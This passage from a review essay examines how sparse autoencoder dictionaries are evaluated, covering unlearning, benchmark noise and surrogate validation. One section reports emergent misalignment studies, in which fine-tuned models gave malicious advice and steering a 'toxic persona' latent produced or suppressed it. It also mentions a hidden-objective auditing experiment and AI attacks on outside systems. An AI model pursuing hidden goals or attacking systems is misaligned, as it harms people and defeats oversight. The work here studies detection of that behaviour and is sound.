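The closest thing to a direct test of dictionary design is by Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*. They fine-tuned four language models on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and then tried to make the models forget some of the authors. They trained ReLU dictionaries of five widths at every layer and weakened the latents that fired most strongly on an author to be forgotten, relative to the others. Their measure, selectivity, is roughly

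$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{forget}}}{\Delta_{\text{retain}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the rise in the model's loss on one set of authors. A value of 1 means that the intervention damages both kinds of knowledge equally.

| Latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| About 16,000 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
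| About 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

In the two larger models, wider dictionaries were much more selective, while in the smallest they were slightly less so. Hatua and colleagues don't compare selectivity with any of the three proxies. Widening a dictionary usually improves reconstruction and interpretability scores, so the trend in the larger models might suggest that those proxies are useful guides there, but other differences could also explain it.

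First, selectivity is a ratio, so it can improve while side effects get worse. In Llama, the intervention raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on the retained authors by 3.0 with the narrowest dictionary and by 23.8 with the widest. A rule like SAEBench's, which limits side effects, might have favoured a narrower dictionary.

Sparsity probably changed too. The training penalty applied to the latents' average strength instead of their sum, so it limited the total less as the dictionary grew. For the GPT-2 models, Hatua and colleagues also lowered the penalty's weight at larger widths.

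The dictionaries were also trained only on the retained authors, and the experiment replaced the model's activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions. These reconstructions may therefore have been less accurate for the forgotten authors, which would raise selectivity even with no latents suppressed.

### Better ways to use the same dictionaries

Later methods claim much better results, mostly with existing dictionaries. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, used another Gemma Scope dictionary of the same width at the same layer as Farrell and colleagues. They changed how to select latents, ranking them partly by their average squared strength instead of how often they fire. They also added a gate, which calculates the share of a text's tokens on which any selected latent fires:

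$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{tokens with a selected latent active}}{\text{all tokens in } x}$$

The program clamps the latents only if this share is higher than in 95% of ordinary texts. Suppose that cutoff is 20%. A question about engineering a virus might activate the latents on 40% of its tokens, so the program would clamp them throughout the text. A history question that mentions a plague might activate them on only 5%, so the program would not clamp them. The original method would have intervened on those tokens.

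This table shows the share of questions the model still answered correctly after unlearning with each method, counting only questions it originally answered correctly in every order. Each method kept at least 99% of the model's original MMLU accuracy.

| Method | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping with a gate | 29.6% | 26.7% |
| Clamping without a gate, as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 52.7% |
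| RMU | 50.0% | 88.0% |

Muhamed and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. At the same clamping strength, better selection lowered accuracy on the biology questions by 8% on average and left MMLU scores similar. The gate allowed much stronger clamping without lowering MMLU scores. They leave the effect of the dictionary's width and training to future work.

In one experiment that does bear on interpretability, they chose 20 latents only by searching the latents' written descriptions for biology or cybersecurity, without any forget set, and still outperformed RMU and the original clamping method. Accurate descriptions can evidently help find the right latents. But they reported the best of nine gate settings for each subject, and they didn't test whether dictionaries with higher interpretability scores do better.

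Clamping leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove the clamp. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) instead fine-tunes the model so that the selected latents stop firing on unwanted texts. On Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered accuracy on WMDP-bio from 68% to 31%, while accuracy on harmless biology questions fell only from 77% to 74%. With RMU, the two accuracies fell to 35% and 68%. The advantage was smaller for cybersecurity, where CRISP's overall score on Llama was less than three points above the best rival's. Ashuach and colleagues warn that the method may work less well with poor dictionaries, but they used public ones and didn't test this.

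*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear detector on the latents without altering them, and replaces the model's answer with "I don't know" when the detector finds the unwanted subject. In two small models, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from about 32% to 0%, while MMLU accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points. A model that had forgotten the subject would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly, so the 0% score shows that the detector blocked the answers, not that the model forgot the subject. The models also knew little about cybersecurity to begin with, since 32% is not far above chance.

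The main comparisons in that paper are with methods that edit the model's weights, so they don't show that the detector needs a dictionary. Smith and colleagues found that an ordinary probe detected harmful requests better than latents did, and a probe might work just as well here. The dictionary did help Li and colleagues explain some false alarms. One latent behind them responded to answers that begin with phrases such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget set but have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

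Most of the progress since 2024 therefore seems to come from better selection and use of latents. Even a large advantage over RMU is weak evidence about which dictionary to choose, because these studies rarely vary the dictionary.

### Random directions as a control

If a dictionary's directions matter for unlearning, random directions should do worse. To test this, Farrell and colleagues used the selected latents to determine when to intervene, but pushed the activation in the direction of a randomly chosen latent. This change made unlearning much worse on Gemma-2-2B but made no difference on Gemma-2B.

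Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar control on LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by gradually filling in masked text. They fine-tuned it to suppress its activations along 64 directions at each of three layers. These are the accuracies at one of the stronger settings:

| Directions suppressed | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
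|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random latents from the dictionary | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Latents selected for cybersecurity | 26.8% | 60.3% |

The selected latents caused the most forgetting but also the most damage. For each point of MMLU accuracy lost, they removed 3.8 points of cybersecurity accuracy, while random directions removed 4.4. This comparison is a little unfair to the selected latents, because their cybersecurity accuracy of 26.8% was already close to guessing and had little room to fall further. But across all the strengths tested, they had no consistent advantage over random directions.

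At this setting, the model also mostly failed to write answers, which a multiple-choice score alone would not have shown. When Seo and Kim gave it 100 cybersecurity prompts, it returned nothing for 91 with the selected latents and for 90 with random directions.

A later test with a newly trained dictionary at a single layer was more favourable. At nearly equal MMLU accuracy, the selected latents lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 40.2%, compared with 42.6% for random directions. However, the test used a single training run, and the model gave fewer valid written answers with the selected latents. The result leaves open the possibility that dictionary quality matters.

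### A dictionary trained for unlearning

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) changed the dictionary itself in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, because they think training for good reconstruction is part of the problem. A narrow target contributes little to the reconstruction error, like the rare features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. In a Qwen model, Zehavi and colleagues estimated that the main background directions had about 329 times as much energy (average squared size) as the main directions left in the forget texts after removing that background. At that ratio, capturing 1% more of the background lowers the loss over three times as much as capturing the target completely.

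Their alternative, SCALPEL, still learns to reconstruct activations, but also to give similar latents to different phrasings of the same facts and different latents to text the model should retain. Zehavi and colleagues report that on TOFU it does substantially better than standard dictionaries and about as well as RMU. This is the best evidence that a different dictionary can improve unlearning, although SCALPEL also uses its own rule for selecting latents. Because SCALPEL learns from the facts to be removed, a new unlearning request could require training a new dictionary.

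## Are the downstream tests fit to judge the proxies by?

Better proxy scores are only weakly associated with better probing and steering. The proxies may be poor, but a good proxy would look just as poor if the downstream tests measured their outcomes badly, or if probing, steering and unlearning were the wrong outcomes to measure.

Noise in either measurement weakens a correlation, according to a standard formula:

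$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Each $R$ is a reliability, the share of variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences. Suppose a noiseless proxy has a true correlation of 0.6 with probing. If half the variation in the probing scores is noise, researchers will observe a correlation of about $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.5} = 0.42$.

### Running the same test five times

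In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six SAEBench tests. It leaves out feature absorption, which diagnoses one particular fault, and unlearning, which needs chat models. Chanin ran each test five times on the same public Gemma Scope dictionary, which has about 65,000 latents. Only the random seed changed between runs, so any spread in the scores was noise.

From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, Chanin calculated how far apart two dictionaries must be, with one run each, before we can be 95% confident that they differ:

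$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The value of $t$ is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
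| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

One-latent probing, the version in most published comparisons, is fairly noisy. The third row uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, and its threshold is almost nine times lower, so more data can remove most of this noise. Targeted probe perturbation is much noisier than one-latent probing, and a dictionary would need nearly double the average score to count as reliably better on it.

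These thresholds cover only noise in the test, but retraining the same design also gives a slightly different dictionary. To measure both sources of variation, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka architecture three times each, changing a single setting between variants. The variant accounted for 39% of the variation in explained variance, 16% in interpretability scores and 5% in SAEBench's one-latent probing. Chance alone would produce a share above 5% about one time in five. Even if the 5% is real, the formula implies that a perfect proxy would have an observed correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.05} = 0.22$ with one-latent probing among dictionaries this similar.

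Noise is a good reason to distrust any ranking of close variants, but it matters much less when the dictionaries are very different. Chanin also compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries with 50 or 100 active latents. Their one-latent probing scores differed by about four times as much as a single dictionary's score varied between checkpoints. Noise of that size would lower a correlation by only about 3%, though this estimate is somewhat low because Chanin trained each dictionary just once. Even so, noise is a poor explanation for the weak trend that Kantamneni and colleagues found across eight architectures.

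The audit didn't include AxBench, so it doesn't show how noisy steering scores are. But the interpretability scores in the study of 90 dictionaries were probably noisier than Chanin's, because they averaged 100 latents per dictionary instead of 1,000. Chanin halved the noise by using the same latents every time, so much of it comes from which latents the test samples. With a tenth as many latents, the standard deviation should be about three times as large, or roughly 0.013. The order of some pairs of dictionaries may therefore be due to chance, and the true correlation with steering is probably a little higher than the reported one.

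### Two tests that can reward worse dictionaries

Noise is a smaller problem for SAEBench's two tests of concept removal than what they measure. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tries to rid a classifier of a misleading cue, such as gender, and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tries to disable the probe for one class and no other. With four professions, the TPP score for profession $c$ is

$$\text{TPP}_c = \Delta_c - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq c} \Delta_j$$

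where each $\Delta$ is the drop in a probe's accuracy. If the dentist probe loses 12 percentage points and the other three lose 2 on average, the score is 0.10. In both tests, the experimenter chooses how many latents to remove. SAEBench has settings from 2 to 500, and Chanin treats 10 as the standard one.

Chanin saved the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries at 28 points during training on 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction, interpretability and probing scores improved over training, but SCR and TPP scores measured with 500 latents removed fell for all four dictionaries. With 10 removed, TPP scores rose slightly, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Someone who relied on SCR would have concluded that training was making these dictionaries worse.

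Longer training may have made the dictionaries worse at keeping concepts separate, because feature absorption lowers the training loss. The Matryoshka dictionaries, whose design resists absorption, didn't decline with 10 latents removed, which fits this explanation. But they did decline with 500 removed, and absorption makes that harder to explain.

The answer is clearer on artificial data, where the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on one such dataset, SynthSAEBench, covering five architectures and seven levels of L0. The main measure of quality pairs latents with true features and averages the cosine similarities within each pair. The following table shows each test's rank correlation with that measure. The three columns are for 1, 4 and 16 latents in probing, and for 10, 100 and 500 latents in the removal tests.

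| Test | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for a single feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for a combination of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

At the standard setting, SCR seems about as good as probing. But Chanin built a perfect dictionary, whose latents have exactly the right directions and fire exactly when the true features do, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. This may be because the test removes the same number of latents, here ten, from every dictionary. A perfect dictionary stores the unwanted attribute in very few latents, so removing the rest of the ten can't reduce the classifier's bias any further and may destroy information it needs. With 500 latents removed, better dictionaries generally scored worse.

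SCR's correlation with quality is also unstable. It ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often the artificial features fire or how much their strength varies, though each variant had only five dictionaries. TPP has no relation to quality at its standard setting. Strangely, it correlates better with quality (0.42) when the test uses rare features that the dictionaries had no room to learn.

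Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests. That leaves a gap in testing the decoder, because probing and the interpretability score depend only on the encoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real dictionary, so that each latent fired as before but had another latent's direction. Five-latent probing accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and the score on RAVEL, the causal editing test, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Such a dictionary would be useless for steering, but neither probing nor the interpretability score would reveal the problem. RAVEL has little noise and uses the decoder, but Chanin couldn't check it against known features because RAVEL needs a real language model.

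Sparse probing tracks the known features fairly well, but it stops being informative among good dictionaries. With 16 latents, nearly every trained dictionary detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their average match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing accuracy should also be unrelated to dictionary quality when the target is a feature the dictionary had no room for. The correlation was low on the main artificial data (0.01 to 0.23 for single features), but it was about 0.7 on two of the variants. A probe can apparently detect a missing feature through other latents that tend to fire with it.

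### What remains of SAEBench's results?

Matryoshka dictionaries led on five of SAEBench's eight metrics, but two of these were the discredited SCR and TPP. A third was absorption, which the architecture's designers set out to reduce, so that lead confirms that the design works but not that the dictionaries are more useful. The leads in sparse probing and causal editing are better evidence, and a lead that holds at many levels of L0 is less likely to be luck than a lead in a single comparison. The case for Matryoshka is weaker than it looked, but it doesn't depend on SCR and TPP.

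The claim that widening a dictionary harms it loses more of its support, because much of the evidence came from SCR and TPP. Only the increase in absorption now supports it.

The whitening experiment holds up better. Its gains on SCR and TPP are now weak evidence, but its 0.055 gain on one-latent probing exceeds the 0.035 needed for a single pair of dictionaries. Sarawatula and Klindt also averaged over several pairs.

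Chanin's thresholds also help interpret the results for the partly random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained. The best of these scored about 0.03 below ordinary dictionaries on both one-latent probing and interpretability. For probing, that is just under Chanin's threshold of 0.035, so one run of each dictionary couldn't establish a difference. The gap is probably real, though, because the ordinary dictionaries scored higher in most of the comparisons over three runs.

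The interpretability gap of 0.03 is nearly twice the threshold of 0.016, but Korznikov and colleagues used a different mix of passages and 200 latents instead of 1,000. When Chanin sampled 200 latents from an ordinary dictionary, the standard deviation was 0.010. That would raise the threshold to about 0.04, so chance could account for the whole gap.

If one run can't reliably separate an ordinary dictionary from one whose directions could barely move, it can't reliably separate two rival architectures either. However, the tests do detect larger differences. Chanin gave one dictionary a random encoder and decoder and adjusted it to the usual L0. It scored 0.744 on five-latent probing and 0.694 on interpretability, compared with 0.858 and 0.790 for the trained original.

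### Known and unknown concepts

The downstream tests may measure the wrong thing, which better measurement wouldn't fix. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that dictionaries are most useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. In probing, steering and unlearning, the researcher names the concept in advance. Once we can name a concept, there are many ways to act on it without a dictionary, such as training a classifier on labelled examples or asking the model in a prompt. Neither is possible if we don't yet know which concept matters.

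Their main example is finding out what makes people click on news headlines. It works like this:

1. The researcher trains a dictionary on numerical representations of the headlines.
2. A program selects the latents that best predict how many people clicked.
3. A language model describes the selected latents, and each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks".

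Surprise is a familiar concept, but the researcher didn't know beforehand that it would predict clicks. Peng and colleagues report that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and that human raters found them more helpful. Those methods also search for unknown concepts, so researchers can compare dictionaries with them fairly on discovery too, even though classifiers trained on labelled examples can't be used for that task.

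Peng and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study of how a model writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended with that word. The researchers intervened on the model and confirmed that it had planned the rhyme. The study used a close relative of sparse autoencoders, and Peng and colleagues treat the two as the same kind of tool.

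They argue that bad latents can still be useful for discovery. If a latent for surprise misses half of the surprising headlines, a probe built on it will perform poorly. But a researcher who only wants a hypothesis can have a language model label all the headlines for surprise, then test directly whether surprise is linked to clicks. That test doesn't require the dictionary, and a false lead will fail it.

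That protects against false leads but not against omissions. If the dictionary has no latent for the concept that matters, the researcher has nothing to test and may never know it is missing. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, since Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on artificial data recovered almost only the common features. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers may consider steering and similar tasks more important than discovery, and don't rule out that dictionaries will become competitive at those tasks.

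### Finding a hidden cause of bad behaviour

The best-documented safety-relevant discovery is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary to find out what had changed inside the model.

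The OpenAI team trained a dictionary with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations. They ran the original and the misaligned models on the same 44 prompts and ranked the latents by how much more active they were, on average, in the misaligned models. They steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest fires on quotes from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed them in the misaligned models.

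The change in this latent's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their comparison. When the team mixed bad examples into good training data, the latent became noticeably more active once 5% of the examples were bad. The ordinary test did not find misalignment until the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for computer code.

This is impressive, but the team already knew about the behaviour and had prompts that reliably produced it. When they ranked latents using only the training data, without those prompts, the toxic persona and three latents for sarcastic characters were still among the top 100. Someone would have had to recognise them in that list, and the team doesn't know whether the later steps would work for someone who didn't know what to look for. They say they made progress faster with the dictionary than with simpler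 methods, which is useful testimony but not a measured comparison. A simpler method, such as subtracting one model's average activations from the other's and steering with the result, could also work, but it would give a single direction with no description instead of a list of candidates to examine.

The finding seems to hold beyond OpenAI's models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared dictionary latents before and after such training in four open-weight models. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the source of these latents and found recurring stories about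 villains and domination.

A 2025 Anthropic experiment came closer to a real search for something unknown. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. The three teams that found it used dictionaries, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke the model into revealing the objective, so the result doesn't show how much the dictionaries contributed.

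### Where the laboratories stand

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had already lowered the priority of dictionaries, announced a broader change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues describe moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to working directly on safety problems. A talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recommends measuring progress on "empirically testable proxy tasks". These practical tasks on today's models are still surrogates, because they stand in for future safety problems, but they are much closer to the outcome than explained variance is.

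Anthropic has made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that its interpretability team used to focus on breaking models down completely into interpretable components. As of December 2026, the team favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Another is the need to investigate real incidents, such as Claude's attacks on outside computer systems, which often requires finding out what the model was "thinking".

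That is a discovery task in Peng and colleagues' sense, because the investigators can't list the possible causes in advance. But Anthropic is also developing a method that competes with dictionaries, natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity directly into text.

The model's own neurons are another rival, and researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argue that the field gave up on them too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in early image models mainly on ordinary design flaws and weak tools, not on superposition. After improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of such a model were easy to interpret. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that the hidden neurons in a language model's MLP layers,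 which are among its main components, are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

Peng and colleagues had held the opposite view, that descriptions fit a dictionary's latents much better than neurons. Cammarata calls the new position a working hypothesis. If it is correct, neurons are an obvious baseline for discovery, because they need no labels and no second network that might miss something.

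### Do the proxies predict discovery?

The main studies in favour of using dictionaries for discovery don't test whether those with better proxy scores find more. Peng and colleagues argue from successful applications. The OpenAI team used only one dictionary, so their results can't show whether one with a lower L0 or higher explained variance would also have contained the toxic persona latent.

Average scores would probably not help much. The OpenAI result depended on 10 latents out of 2.1 million. A standard interpretability test samples 1,000 latents, so it has about a 0.5% chance of including any of those 10. The dictionary's score would be practically the same with or without them. Latents that rarely fire also have little effect on explained variance.

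A high interpretability score also doesn't guarantee that latents are specific enough. Peng and colleagues point out that if the "rabbit" latent had fired on all animals, it would have been hard to tell whether the model had planned its rhyme. Yet a judge given the description "animals" could accurately predict when such a latent fires.

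## How could a dictionary metric be validated as a surrogate?

Statisticians validated blood pressure by collecting many trials and checking whether the treatments that lowered it most also prevented the most strokes. Researchers could do the same for dictionaries, with a design change in place of a treatment. The change could be a new activation function, a wider dictionary or a different L0. The study would go like this:

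1. The experimenter trains two dictionaries on the same model, layer and data, changing one design choice between them.
2. The experimenter scores both on the proxy and on the task, and records the two differences, $\Delta_S$ for the proxy and $\Delta_Y$ for the task.
3. Repeating this for many different changes gives a graph of $\Delta_Y$ against $\Delta_S$, with one point per change.
4. If the points lie close to a line, the experimenter uses the line to predict $\Delta_Y$ for changes left out of the fit.

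Whitening a TopK dictionary gives one such point, a change of −0.044 in explained variance and 0.055 in probing. One point is not enough, because almost any marker a treatment affects can be rescaled to reproduce the treatment's average effect on the outcome, as *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) shows. Multiplying the change in explained variance by −1.25 would reproduce whitening's effect on probing exactly, but it would also imply that worse reconstruction always improves probing.

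### What existing collections of dictionaries allow

SAEBench is the best place to start, because Karvonen and colleagues trained comparable dictionaries and published the scores. They aimed for six L0 values per combination of model, width and architecture. With two models, three widths and seven architectures, a complete grid would have 252 dictionaries. Comparing each ReLU dictionary with its counterparts in the other six architectures would then give 216 matched pairs without any new training.

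But those 216 pairs contain only six different changes, each repeated in 36 settings. Like 36 trials of each of six drugs, they would show how consistent each change's effects are, but they would be a poor guide to the effects of a seventh change. The pairs are also not perfectly matched on sparsity, since only the TopK designs let the experimenter set L0 exactly, and many of the suite's scores correlate strongly with sparsity.

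The grid also seems to have one training run per combination, so nobody can tell a design's effect from chance variation between runs. In Chanin's public collection, only four closely related Matryoshka variants have three runs each. Getting both many kinds of change and repeated runs would require a new collection.

Such a collection should include small changes. When Chanin compared dictionaries, the rankings from different metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.44 for four very different dictionaries, but 0.08 for four similar ones. A proxy that works for large changes may therefore be little help with the small ones designers usually test.

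Researchers could also use these data to build a combined proxy, as Margueritte and colleagues do with several medical markers. Karvonen and colleagues object that merging their metrics into one score would require arbitrary weights. Weights fitted to predict performance on a particular task wouldn't be arbitrary, but fitting them would require data from even more design changes.

### Why agreement on single outputs is not enough

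Companies that build products on language models have a similar problem. Before releasing a change, such as a new prompt, they often have a language model grade a sample of outputs. This is quicker than an A/B test, in which the company gives the new version to randomly chosen users and measures what they do. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level validation to these grades.

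Companies usually check a grader by comparing its grades with people's on individual outputs. Schultzberg argues that this doesn't show whether a change that raises the grades will also help users. Even meeting Prentice's criterion isn't enough to show this. In one constructed example, every change raises the score by 1 or 2 points and affects users only through what the score measures. But the effect of each point on users differs between changes, and it is negative for half of them. A change therefore has a 50% chance of harming users, whether it raises the score by 1 point or 2.

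People and automated judges largely agree on when a latent fires, but that doesn't show that a dictionary design with a higher interpretability score will steer better.

Schultzberg tested the method on headline experiments from Upworthy, a news site that showed readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it described what readers would get. Across 183 experiments, the change in rating explained almost none of the change in click rate (R² = 0.023 after correcting for noise).

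Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise can't explain the result. The test was harsh, though, because a headline that tells readers everything gives them less reason to click. The result shows that a precise score can be useless for predicting an outcome, but it doesn't show that scores from language models usually are.

### How noise hides a real link

Noise weakens a correlation between effects just as it weakens one between scores. In terms of R², the formula is

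$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = \kappa_S \, \kappa_Y \, R^2_{\text{true}}, \qquad \kappa_S = \frac{\Omega_S}{\Omega_S + V_S}, \qquad \kappa_Y = \frac{\Omega_Y}{\Omega_Y + V_Y}$$

Here $\Omega_S$ is how much the true effects on the score vary from one change to another, and $V_S$ is the variance of the measurement noise. $\Omega_Y$ and $V_Y$ are the corresponding quantities for the outcome, so each $\kappa$ is a reliability.

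Schultzberg gives the example of a customer support agent. The true effects on its score have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, so $\kappa_S = 4/5 = 0.8$. For the share of customers whose problem it solves, both variances are 0.09, so $\kappa_Y = 0.5$. If the true R² is 0.6, the company will observe an R² of $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$.

The loss could be far greater when the dictionaries are similar. Among Chanin's Matryoshka variants, the design accounted for 39% of the variation in explained variance and 5% of the variation in one-latent probing. If we treat those shares as reliabilities, a perfect link between the two measures would appear as an R² of $0.39 \times 0.05 \approx 0.02$, about the same as for the headlines. On the larger probing test, which uses 113 datasets, the design accounted for 27% of the variation, so a perfect link would appear as an R² of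 0.11. Averaging five training runs of each design would raise that R² to about 0.5. These figures are probably somewhat too low, because Chanin's calculation counts improvement during training as noise.

The steering results may also understate the link. For normally distributed scores, the pooled rank correlation of 0.298 that Wang and colleagues found corresponds to an R² of about 0.20. If the measurements were as reliable as in the support agent example, the true R² would be about 0.5. Under the same assumption, the average correlation of 0.165 at matched L0 would correspond to a true R² of only 0.16. The published figures can't be corrected until someone measures the real reliabilities, but the weak correlations don't yet prove that the interpretability score is a poor proxy.

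Correcting for noise can also make a proxy look better than it is. Schultzberg subtracts the known noise from the observed variances, which assumes that the errors in the two measurements are uncorrelated. In a simulation where the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the corrected R² averaged 0.86, although the true value was 0.60.

In dictionary studies, the proxy and task scores could easily share errors. Wang and colleagues steered with 100 of the latents they had scored for interpretability and used the same descriptions, so one bad description can lower both the interpretability and steering scores. A lucky training run can also raise both. An experimenter comparing designs could avoid this by training each design at least twice, then measuring the proxy on one run and the task on another.

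Testing only a filtered set of changes causes a different error. If a company runs A/B tests only on changes that have already passed a check on the score, the recorded scores vary less than they otherwise would, and subtracting the full noise can remove too much variation. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this turned a true R² of 0.6 into an apparent 1. SAEBench's architectures may have passed a similar filter, because designers tend to publish changes that improve reconstruction. A validation study should therefore include designs that failed to improve it.

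The set would also have to be large. Schultzberg simulated sets of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation in both measurements. Even after correction, the estimated R² was typically off by about 0.17.

### How large must a gain be?

An R² doesn't tell a designer what to do with a particular gain. For that, statisticians use the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest gain on the marker that makes a real benefit likely enough. The fall of about 7 mmHg that Lassere and colleagues estimated for strokes is a threshold of this kind. If the effects are normally distributed and positively related, Schultzberg's formula for it is

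$$s^* = \mu_S + \left(z\sqrt{v} - \mu_Y\right)\frac{\Omega_S + \sigma_S^2}{\Omega_{SY}}$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$ are the average effects of past changes on the score and the outcome, and $\Omega_{SY}$ is the covariance of the true effects. The noise in the new score has variance $\sigma_S^2$, and $v$ is the variance that remains in the outcome once the score is known. The value of $z$ depends on how much risk the company accepts. It is 1.28 for a 10% chance that the change doesn't help.

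For the support agent, this gives

$$0.5 + (1.28 \times 0.216 - 0.05) \times \frac{5}{0.465} \approx 2.94$$

The company can release a change without an A/B test if the score rises by at least 2.94 percentage points. By the same reasoning, it can drop a change if the score falls by 3.02 points or more. Everything in between still needs a test, which is most changes unless the link is very strong:

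| True R² | Gain needed (percentage points) | Changes settled without a test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 43% |

For the headlines, the threshold was 134 points on a scale of 100, so every headline would need a test.

A threshold for dictionaries would differ from Chanin's smallest reliable differences. A gain of 0.02 in the interpretability score may be large enough to show that one dictionary really scores higher than another but too small to predict better steering. The threshold could also change with the language model, much as Hsiao and Parast expect the relation between marker and outcome to vary between trials.

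### The danger of pooling unlike changes

Combining different kinds of change can create a link that exists in none of them. Suppose changes of one kind lower both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, and changes of another kind raise both by 3. Within each kind, the two effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. In the combined data, each variance is $1 + 9 = 10$ and the covariance is 9, so

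$$R^2 = \frac{9^2}{10 \times 10} = 0.81$$

The score identifies which kind of change is better, but it is useless for choosing between two changes of the same kind.

Pooling can also make a rule unsafe. In one simulation, Schultzberg combined a group with an R² of 0.72 and another with an R² of 0.02, which gave 0.27 overall. A rule based on the combined data was supposed to limit failures to 5% of released changes, but 10.6% failed in the weaker group.

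The same danger exists in dictionary studies. If most of the variation in a study came from changes in L0, which usually move reconstruction and probing together, explained variance would look like a good proxy, and a designer who relied on it would reject whitening.

Schultzberg advises defining the groups before looking at the results, then checking whether the line has the same slope in each. For dictionaries, sensible groups would be changes in L0, width, architecture and training method, with each language model kept separate. But splitting the data into groups makes the sample size problem worse. Schultzberg's ten groups of headlines had only 9 to 27 experiments each, and none showed a clear link.

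### Bias in a model judge

A language model that grades outputs makes mistakes, but they do little harm if they are equally common for the two versions being compared. If the model recognises 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones, a real difference between the versions will appear 15% smaller, but the better version will still score higher.

Now suppose the judge recognises only 87% of the new version's good answers, perhaps because of their style. The old version gives good answers 63% of the time and the new one 65%. The judge passes

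$$0.90 \times 0.63 + 0.05 \times 0.37 = 58.55\%$$

of the old version's answers and

$$0.87 \times 0.65 + 0.05 \times 0.35 = 58.30\%$$

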